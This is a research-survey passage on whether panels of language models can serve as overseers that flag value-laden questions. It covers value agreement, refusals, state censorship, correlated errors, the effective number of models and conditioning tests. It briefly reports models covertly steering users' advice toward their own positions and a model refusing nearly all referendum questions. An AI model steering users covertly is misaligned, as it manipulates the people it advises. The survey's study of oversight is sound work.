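For three of the five question types, the people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. When a question allowed several reasons, the researchers measured *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of reasons both chose divided by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. When a question allowed only one reason, they counted how often two choices matched.

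| Reasons compared | People with people | Leading models with one another | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday moral verdicts (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind verdicts on excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (matches) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is or isn't fair (matches) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

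The models therefore agreed with each other more than the people did, in both their verdicts and their reasons. In one question, somebody says they need not pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. If a panel of models had been asked for its reasons, it would have agreed again, on a reason that most of the people had not given. Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and that their five annotators shared a broadly Central European background.

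### Dilemmas that divide people

Failing to identify a question as value-laden matters most when people disagree about it. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The dataset includes 51,776 human verdicts, so the researchers knew how evenly people had split on each dilemma. They rewrote the posts and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as coming from the forum, to reduce the chance that models were repeating memorised verdicts.

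Ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and from models. The shares were close when people nearly all agreed, and the gap grew as people became more divided. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the average gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models. Even the best models often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

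A mixed panel came closer to the human split but still had a gap of about 0.3 on these dilemmas. If people divide 50 to 50, a gap of that size could mean the panel divides 80 to 20. Its Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws differ, would then be 0.32 instead of 0.5. A low threshold might still flag such a question as value-laden. But some of that variation would come from models changing their own answers between repetitions, and Russo and colleagues do not report how often different models disagreed. They do show that a panel can make a dispute look more settled than it is.

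The models also relied on fewer values when they explained their verdicts. The researchers sorted the values mentioned into 60 groups, and the ten most common made up 82 per cent of the models' mentions and 35 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. These models are now old, and the human verdicts come from people who choose to comment on one forum, so the size of the gap may differ for current models or the general public.

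### Questionnaires and referendums

Political questions should fit premise 2 better, since parties exist largely to represent different values. The evidence is mixed, even within one study. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models released up to March 2026 a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates. One question is whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. All the models fell in a narrow region left of the parliamentary average. On the main left-right scale, they varied less than members did within each of four of the six major parties.

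The average agreement between 19 leading models was 92.3 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent between politicians of the same party. This does not necessarily mean that two models gave the same answer to 92.3 per cent of the questions. The study codes "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, and its usual agreement score subtracts the squared difference between answers:

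agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²).

"Rather yes" and "rather no" differ by 50 points, which lowers the score only a quarter as much as a full "yes" against a full "no". If the figure for pairs of models uses this formula, two models could score 92.3 per cent even if one answered "rather yes" and the other "rather no" to 31 per cent of the questions, as long as they matched exactly on the rest. As with the value profiles, a high summary score is compatible with many individual disagreements.

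Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.20, Mistral Large, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Command A. Their votes in German differed widely. Llama voted yes on 31 proposals (65 per cent) and Grok on only three, so the two disagreed on at least 28.

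The difference between Llama's and Grok's votes may not reflect different political values. Grok voted no on 91 per cent of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and on 94 per cent of those where yes was the conservative choice. Mistral also voted no on most proposals of both kinds. Barmettler describes this as aversion to change, which could be a value, since some people think reforms need a strong case, or just a habit of answering no. Mistral's share of yes votes rose from 17 per cent in German to 82 per cent in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. A settled preference for the status quo should not depend so heavily on language.

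### Twenty-four disputed issues

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, January 2026) reports nine models' answers to 24 questions, many about international conflicts. It gives each model's stance on each issue, so the results can show what a flag would have done. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini, a DeepSeek model and small versions of Mistral and Llama 3. The researchers asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer.

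All nine models agreed on 11 of the 24 questions. Some of these are fairly uncontroversial, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, but others are among the most bitterly disputed in world politics. Every model sided with the Palestinians when it had to say which side is justified in the Israel-Palestine conflict, and with Greece over Turkey in the dispute about islands in the Aegean. Because the models agreed, a panel of them would not have shown the overseer that people disagree about these questions.

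On seven of the other 13 issues, only one model differed from the rest. When one of nine models differs, the simple pairwise score is 0.22, because eight of the 36 pairs disagree. The score is 0.39 when two models differ and exactly 0.5 when three do. With the earlier threshold of 0.5, the overseer would flag only one of the 24 questions, on which the models split five to four. That question is whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2010. It is mainly about historical causes and is arguably one of the more factual questions on the list.

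The make-up of the panel affects these scores. Four of the nine models come from OpenAI, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same stance on all 24 issues. The language of the prompt also affects the scores. GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece when prompted in Greek and Turkey when prompted in Turkish. For disputes between countries with different languages, the models' stances reversed between the two languages in 37 per cent of cases.

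DeepSeek was the only model to answer that China respects the rights of minorities, and the only one to support China's position on the disputed waters of the South China Sea. This fits the claim in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2026), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, which Barmettler summarises as Chinese models favouring centralised government and Western models favouring liberal-democratic values. But Barmettler found no difference between models from different countries on the Swiss questionnaire, and Huang and colleagues found none in their everyday dilemmas.

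These findings are compatible if a developer's country matters mainly on topics that its government cares about. The Chinese government has no obvious stake in the Swiss minimum wage or in who takes a toddler to a party. If that is right, adding Chinese models to a Western panel would help an overseer notice disputes about Tibet or the South China Sea, but add little variety on most other value-laden questions.

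### Taking a side or declining to

Two models with the same values can give different answers to a political question because they read it differently. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), a panel of models scored political actors on how far they supported the regime. Three other models then examined the 22 widest disagreements on that scale and attributed 64 per cent of them to interpretation, mostly because panel members had scored the same actor against different regimes. For an insurgent group that runs its own territory, "the regime" could mean the national government or the group itself.

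Models may also differ in their *answering policy*, meaning whether they tend to take a side, set out both sides or decline to answer. The best evidence comes from the Swedish election of September 2026. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, speeches, letters and other texts about 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour (+2) through balanced (0) to entirely against (−2). The researchers had not yet finished checking its ratings against human ones. The table covers the prompts that did not tell the model whether the proposal was a good or a bad idea.

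| Model | Proposals with mostly balanced texts | Proposals with texts mostly entirely in favour | Average correlation with the other models | Average distance from the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT Chat Latest (May 2026) | 77 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
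| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The last two columns help separate values from answering policy. Correlation depends on whether two models favour the same proposals, while distance also depends on how strongly they favour them. If one model's scores were always half of another's, their correlation would be 1 but they would still be some distance apart. GPT was the furthest from the other models, yet its correlation with them was nearly as high as Mistral's. It ranked the proposals much as they did and mostly wrote more balanced texts. Grok had the lowest correlation, so it differed more in which proposals it supported.

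Grok's one-sided texts on 50 proposals are weak evidence that it holds an opinion on each, because even the supposedly neutral prompts could invite support. One asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Under these prompts, no model wrote mostly negative texts about any proposal, although the models nearly always did when the prompt called the proposal a bad idea. Grok's scores on two gender proposals that point in opposite directions are stronger evidence. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, where the other models averaged +0.83, and +1.92 on repealing Sweden's law on changing legal gender, where the others averaged +0.79. A habit of agreeing with the prompt would have raised Grok's score on both.

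An overseer who treats "balanced" as a separate answer would count GPT and Grok as disagreeing on most of these issues, even where neither text opposes the proposal. Asking for a plain verdict avoids this problem but can hide reservations. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models for their positions on past United Nations resolutions, and all four supported one that aimed to reduce poverty. The paper suggests that when the prompt asks only for a verdict, approval of such an aim can outweigh doubts about related development policies.

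Forcing models to choose between answers can also reveal leanings that don't show in balanced texts. The six models in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) could argue either side of 220 contested questions almost equally well and showed little position of their own. When they had to choose between two answers, each model showed a position, and the paper finds that models covertly steer their advice towards it. So models in a panel may have opposed leanings even when they write balanced essays, and those leanings can affect users.

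One-word answers create another difficulty because someone has to interpret them. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two models rated answers about gun control from 0 for free access to 10 for near-total restriction. One question was whether people should "just have free access to guns". GPT-5.5 rated a bare "Yes" as 0 and nearly always rated a bare "No" as 6, while Claude Opus 4.8 rated both as 5. If an overseer relied on Claude's ratings, two models that gave opposite answers would appear to agree.

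### Refusals and restrictions on information

Refusing is the most extreme answering policy, and it isn't obvious how to count a refusal. Suppose five models in a panel of six refuse a question about abortion and one answers it. If a refusal counts as an answer, five of the 15 pairs differ and the score is 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5. If the overseer drops refusals, only one answer is left, with nothing to compare it to. Either way, the overseer doesn't flag a question about one of the most familiar value-laden topics.

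Refusals are an unreliable sign to the overseer that a developer considers a topic sensitive, because they can depend on small details of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the Swiss referendum questions when it saw a short summary in German, and 13 per cent when it saw the full official text. Barmettler also found the opposite pattern in Grok, which refused more often when given more text, in both German and French. Models that avoid taking sides do not always refuse most often, either. In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues found that GPT wrote balanced texts most often but refused only 0.2 per cent of requests, while DeepSeek took a side more often and refused 2.9 per cent.

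Models sometimes refuse factual questions. Barmettler cites a study by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh in which Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19 per cent in English. A panel of models could therefore split over Putin's record even if all of them learned the same facts, because one refuses a question that the others answer.

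Governments can cause such splits too. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) examines the results. The clearest example in Alali and colleagues' study is whether China is violating human rights in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority. Eight models answered that it is, while DeepSeek replied that the allegations were "unfounded and often politically motivated".

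Much of this dispute is about what happened, such as how many people the authorities detained and how guards treated them, though people may also disagree about what counts as a human rights violation. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that serious violations had taken place. The researchers asked DeepSeek the question in four other ways, and its stance changed in two of them. This suggests that the model had learned the other account and that its first answer reflected what its developer wanted it to say.

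A flag on the Xinjiang question would therefore lead the overseer to look for a dispute about values when they should check the evidence first. With only one dissenter among nine models, the question would probably not be flagged at all. If every model on the panel were under the same restrictions, they might all agree on the official account, and the overseer would then mistake a censored answer for a settled fact.

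## Shared training data and correlated errors

If censorship can lead a whole panel to the same false account, so can anything else the models have in common. Premise 3 excludes this by assuming that the facts are the only shared cause of the models' agreement. Researchers can test that assumption on questions with an answer key by checking how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Models that err independently should often pick different ones.

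### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two good models agree on most questions just by being right.

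Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly at random would choose the same option 33 per cent of the time. The average pair did so 60 per cent of the time, so comparing two models would reveal a problem on only about 40 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and the average pair matched on 42 per cent of those both got wrong, against 13 per cent by chance.

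Random choice is a weak baseline because test writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain answer letters. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models picked the same wrong option on 50 to 71 per cent of the questions both missed, compared with 27 to 38 per cent under the baseline. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and in one of the three the difference could be due to chance. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, which is a problem for all research of this kind because two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as sharing an error.

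More accurate models share more of their errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

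κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models of given accuracy would match if they were otherwise independent. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right. Both should be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. They should choose the same wrong answer in a third of those joint errors, so expected agreement is 81.3 per cent. If they actually match on 90 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. κ was higher among more accurate models. This is only partly independent confirmation, since the models came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

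Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty may explain little of why better models share more errors, even though the questions they still miss are the hardest ones. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, since they make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for Gemini alone.

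Models also share errors on questions that are not multiple choice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters gave unrelated numbers scattered around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the events happened, their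 errors would have a correlation of 0.96. All three models also overestimated how likely the events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error.

### How models come to resemble one another

The most obvious cause of correlated errors is overlapping web text, which can spread a common misconception to every model. Models can also share gaps in their training data. Fourteen of the 15 models missed a question about a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent to appear in the models' training text.

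The overlap in training data is hard to measure from outside because most leading developers do not publish their training text. Spiro offers indirect evidence. Across five topics, human forecasters' average errors before ChatGPT's release correlated at 0.87 with the models' average errors, which suggests that the models picked up human biases from what people wrote. But five topics is a very small sample, and the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

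Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, or use other models to label training data, because human labour is slow and expensive. The clearest measurements concern models with a common ancestor. Kim and colleagues found that when a text-only Llama and the image-processing version Meta built on it were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Across the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to this rate of agreement. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, matched on 99.9 per cent of their joint errors, although neither company has announced any connection. It is not known how much copying between companies contributes to the general pattern.

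Similar feedback data could have the same effect. If raters everywhere reward the same kind of answer, post-training will push models towards it. Spiro suggests this as a cause but does not test it. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This fits the idea, though they call their analysis preliminary.

Similar rules of behaviour are the most speculative source of correlated answers. Other developers are free to adapt the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, but that doesn't show how many have done so or how much it changed their models. Borrowed rules would probably affect which values a model favours and when it declines to take a side more than how it answers factual questions, such as what year a railway station opened.

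The features that Kim and colleagues measured, such as company and accuracy, explained 61 per cent of the variation between pairs of models on HELM and 34 per cent on Hugging Face. Changing the design of the network may do little to make errors more diverse, since Goel and colleagues found that models with the alternative Mamba architecture may not be different enough.

### The effective number of models

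The *effective number of models* is the number of fully independent models that would provide as much information as the panel.

The formula comes from asking how much averaging reduces error. Suppose the errors of *k* models each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is φ. If the errors were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/*k*. With correlation, the variance is

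(σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

because each model's error overlaps with those of the other *k* − 1 models. The average of *n* independent models has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

If φ is 0, the effective number is *k*. If φ is 1, it is 1, however many models there are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the effective number of votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18.

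| Models in the panel | Effective number if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.2 | If φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 2.52 |

Adding similar models to the panel raises the effective number toward a limit of 1/φ, which is about 2.6 for a correlation of 0.391.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1 per cent. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

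"Wrong" here means that a judge disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed. The data also offer modest support for the flag, since the judges tended to disagree more on items where people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.30.

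The average correlation between pairs of models' errors doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In one panel, a different pair of models is wrong on each of the first three questions, and no model is wrong on the fourth. In another, a different single model is wrong on each of the first three, and all three are wrong on the fourth. In both panels, any two models are both wrong on exactly one question, so every pairwise correlation is 0. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the second panel and on none in the first.

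Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), compared with about 2 per cent predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain.

### False agreement

For an overseer who compares two models, the worst case is *false agreement*, in which both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express its rate as

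false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap from correlation.

In their example, one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent, or 100 and 50 out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, both models accept the same 5 claims (0.5 per cent), and comparing them exposes 45 of the better model's 50 errors. If the weaker model also makes all of the better model's errors, both accept the same 50 claims (5 per cent), and the comparison exposes none. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 25 of the same claims, and the comparison exposes about half of the better model's errors.

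The formula also shows that more accurate models can share a larger fraction of their errors and still be safer to rely on. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, they agree in accepting 7.2 per cent of false claims. If each accepts 5 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, they agree in accepting 2.6 per cent. However, comparing the more accurate models exposes only 48 per cent of either model's errors, while comparing the first pair exposes 64 per cent.

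Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. A family is a developer's line of related models, such as Llama or Qwen. To compare families, they used two kinds of *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

| | Both models from one family | Models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
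| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation between models' errors with both kinds of probe, but false agreement hardly changed. The correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so lowering it a little removes about one percentage point at most. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so the choice of family matters little by comparison. Accuracy mattered more than family. The mass-mean probes had less false agreement than the models' own yes-or-no answers (9.1 against 13.3 per cent), almost entirely because they made fewer errors.

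Kohli's results give little reason to expect that a panel comparing written answers would gain more from mixing families than these probes did. Judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

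### Checking with complementary claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without one. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask about each separately. For example, one claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other is that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and an overseer can know this without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they certainly share an error.

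Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10 per cent, but the check shows only that it is at least 6 per cent. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so the check cannot distinguish them from correct answers.

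The check therefore finds more false agreement when the models contradict themselves more often, and it would find almost none in a model trained to be consistent. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to answer yes, it caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset.

An overseer can use the same check on value-laden questions, for a different purpose. If every model accepts both "euthanasia should be legal" and "euthanasia should be illegal", their agreement reflects a habit of saying yes, and the overseer learns nothing from it about their values. If they all accept the first and reject the second, they have taken a consistent position, but the check can't show whether people share it.

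### What an unflagged question may hide

Agreement can therefore mean that the models are right, share an error, or share values. A panel would agree that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. In the summer of 2026, it might have agreed on the wrong exponent for matrix multiplication. In Alali and colleagues' study, nine models agreed that Greece is right about the Aegean islands, which many people in Turkey would dispute. The disagreement score is 0 in all three cases, so the overseer can't distinguish them using only the panel's answers.

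When a panel of models agrees on a false date, the overseer correctly classifies the question as factual but trusts a wrong answer. Correlated errors even reduce the number of factual questions mistaken for value-laden ones, because models that make the same mistake do not disagree. Shared values, however, lead models to agree on value-laden questions, which the overseer then misclassifies as settled facts.

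In the earlier invented batch of 500 factual and 500 value-laden questions, 550 questions had no flag, and 150 of those were value-laden. If the models shared more values, they might split on only 13 per cent of the value-laden questions, roughly the rate at which three leading models split on the moral questions in Machidon and colleagues' test. Then 835 questions would have no flag, and 435 of those, more than half, would be value-laden.

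Some questions combine the two problems. All 15 models missed a Colombian criminal-law question about when the law begins to protect life, which Manrique and colleagues attribute to contested legal doctrine. The answer key marks one doctrine as correct. An overseer who saw most of the models choose the same option would have had no sign that lawyers disagree.

### Where consensus still works

Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve problems separately and took the most common answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, that answer was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the most common of 32 answers from one model. The exam has only 30 problems, but the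 panel also did better on a larger set of olympiad problems.

Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, all four models agreed on 85 per cent, and 99.5 per cent of those unanimous answers were right.

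This seems to conflict with Kohli's nine judges, whose errors were less correlated, at 0.391, and whose unanimous verdicts were wrong far more often. A likely explanation is the number of possible answers. Two models can fail on the same mathematics problem and still give different numbers, so the overseer sees them disagree. Liu calculates how often a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer:

shared-error floor = chance that all *M* models are wrong × *s*<sup>*M*</sup>,

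where *s* is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. If all four models are wrong on 10 per cent of the questions and *s* is 0.3, they agree on a wrong answer on fewer than 0.1 per cent of them. If *s* is 0.9, they do so on 6.6 per cent. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the figure is the full 10 per cent.

The measured floor was 0 on the AIME, 0.4 per cent on MATH-500, 3 per cent on GPQA and 14 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question. In some of the GPQA cases, every model applied the same textbook convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual unit when the question called for another. The exact figures may depend on how Liu ran the test, because the panel was right on only 37 per cent of GPQA questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right on 63 per cent of Ding's sample.

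The overseer therefore faces a trade-off in how to phrase the question. Requiring a yes or no reveals a split over euthanasia that balanced essays would hide, but it also means that models that are all wrong about a fact will give the same answer. Asking for a date or a number exposes more of those shared errors but causes more false alarms on hard factual questions.

### Choosing a panel

An overseer can judge the independence of candidate models more reliably by measuring how their errors overlap than by checking which companies made them. This takes a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to those the panel will face. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. The overseer should also record how often all the models fail together, since Chen showed that this can't be determined from the average correlation.

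Choosing models from different developers is still a sensible starting point. On a mixed set of tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models from different families, a small but real difference. Two versions of one model, or a model and its descendant, should not count as two members of a panel.

Accuracy matters most if the overseer wants to trust the answers. A weak model may make unusual errors, but it makes many of them, and each can cause a false alarm. Even a capable model can be redundant. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of other members, from Kohli's panel raised majority-vote accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Liu adds that when one model is much stronger than the rest, a vote does no better than that model alone.

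Three to five models are usually enough. Five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90 per cent of the full panel's information. On difficult mathematics, Liu found that adding models kept improving results up to six, the largest panel tested.

Overseers need to shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions each time they ask them, or they could mistake a model's preference for certain answer letters for a shared belief or a real disagreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models and found that, apart from general skill, the largest pattern was a preference of this kind, which came mainly from one small model.

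These tests can't measure whether models agree on values, because they all need an answer key. Two models can make different mistakes in chemistry and still give the same answer about euthanasia. To find out whether a panel can detect value-laden questions, the overseer should also test it on questions that surveys show people are divided on, and check how often the models disagree. If they rarely do, adding a model that takes the other side will help more than adding another accurate model that agrees with the rest.

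## Finding the cause of a disagreement

A panel's disagreement score doesn't show why the models disagree. To learn more, an overseer can run a *conditioning test*, in which they specify a fact, a definition or a value in the prompt, ask the panel again, and check whether the disagreement shrinks. For example, if five models give different opening years for a railway station but agree once they have read the archive's record, they disagreed because they lacked a fact.

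The tests work best in order, starting with repeating the question unchanged. The overseer should keep each addition in the prompt for later tests. For example, if the overseer specifies a value but leaves out the evidence, the models may make different guesses about the facts.

### Repeating the question

The overseer first asks each model the same question several times, in a few wordings. Suppose model A answers yes six times in ten and model B four times in ten. Two answers from A will differ 48 per cent of the time, and an answer from A will differ from an answer from B 52 per cent of the time, so nearly all the apparent disagreement between the models is random variation. If instead A always answers yes and B always answers no, the difference between them is real.

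A model may give the same wrong answer every time, such as 1942 for the year the United States entered the Second World War. Many systems also let the user set the randomness to zero, which makes a model repeat itself almost exactly whether or not it has any basis for its answer.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) presents a method for inferring the source of a model's uncertainty from how its repeated answers to the same question vary. The method also tries to identify the specific knowledge that is missing. This could help with the railway station, where the missing knowledge is a date.

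### Supplying the evidence

Next, the overseer gives every model the same relevant documents. For a question about the exponent of matrix multiplication, the document would be the November 2026 proof. If the models then agree, their disagreement was probably about the facts.

A question can be partly about values even if evidence settles the disagreement over it. Suppose five models split over whether a hospital should pay for an expensive drug, then all answer no after reading a trial in which the drug did nothing. Their disagreement was about the drug's effect, but the question was also about how to spend money. Values stopped affecting the answer only because no sensible set of values favours paying for a useless drug.

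The documents may also conflict. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, sets of passages about climate and health that sometimes contradicted one another. For example, the sources gave both 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C for the warming caused by greenhouse gases. The models often failed to report such conflicts and instead picked one answer, wrongly reconciled the two, or declined to answer. If all five members of a panel picked the same figure, the overseer would think the evidence was settled even though the sources disagreed.

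Documents that argue for a conclusion can produce agreement without correcting any factual mistake. A pamphlet in favour of legal euthanasia, for example, might move the whole panel to yes. The overseer should therefore supply findings that both sides accept and leave out recommendations. Where that is difficult, the overseer can run the test twice, using a pamphlet from each side. If the panel agrees with whichever pamphlet it has just read, its agreement is not evidence about the question.

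A disagreement may be factual even when the evidence does not change it. The documents may be inconclusive, or a developer may have trained a model to keep to an official account, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek on Xinjiang.

### Fixing the definition

A clearer codebook made both people and models agree more in the political-science experiment, but a single new definition is a weak test of what caused a disagreement, since an arbitrary rule can also produce agreement. Trying at least two serious definitions is a better test. For example, every model should answer that Pluto is not a planet under the International Astronomical Union's definition, but that it is one under a definition that requires only a round body orbiting the Sun. If the models agree with each other under each definition but their shared answer changes between definitions, the question has a contested premise. If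 they stay split under both, the definition was not the main problem.

Models that agree under a fixed definition can still disagree about values, as with the word "democratic". The overseer can check for this by asking the panel which definition better suits the purpose. If the models disagree on that question, the new disagreement would need its own tests.

### Fixing the value

In the last test, the overseer tells every model to prioritize the same value, asks the question, and then repeats it with a different value. For euthanasia, one prompt could prioritize people's control over their own lives and another the protection of life. If the panel moves to yes under the first prompt and no under the second, and both prompts contain the same facts and definitions, the answer depends on values.

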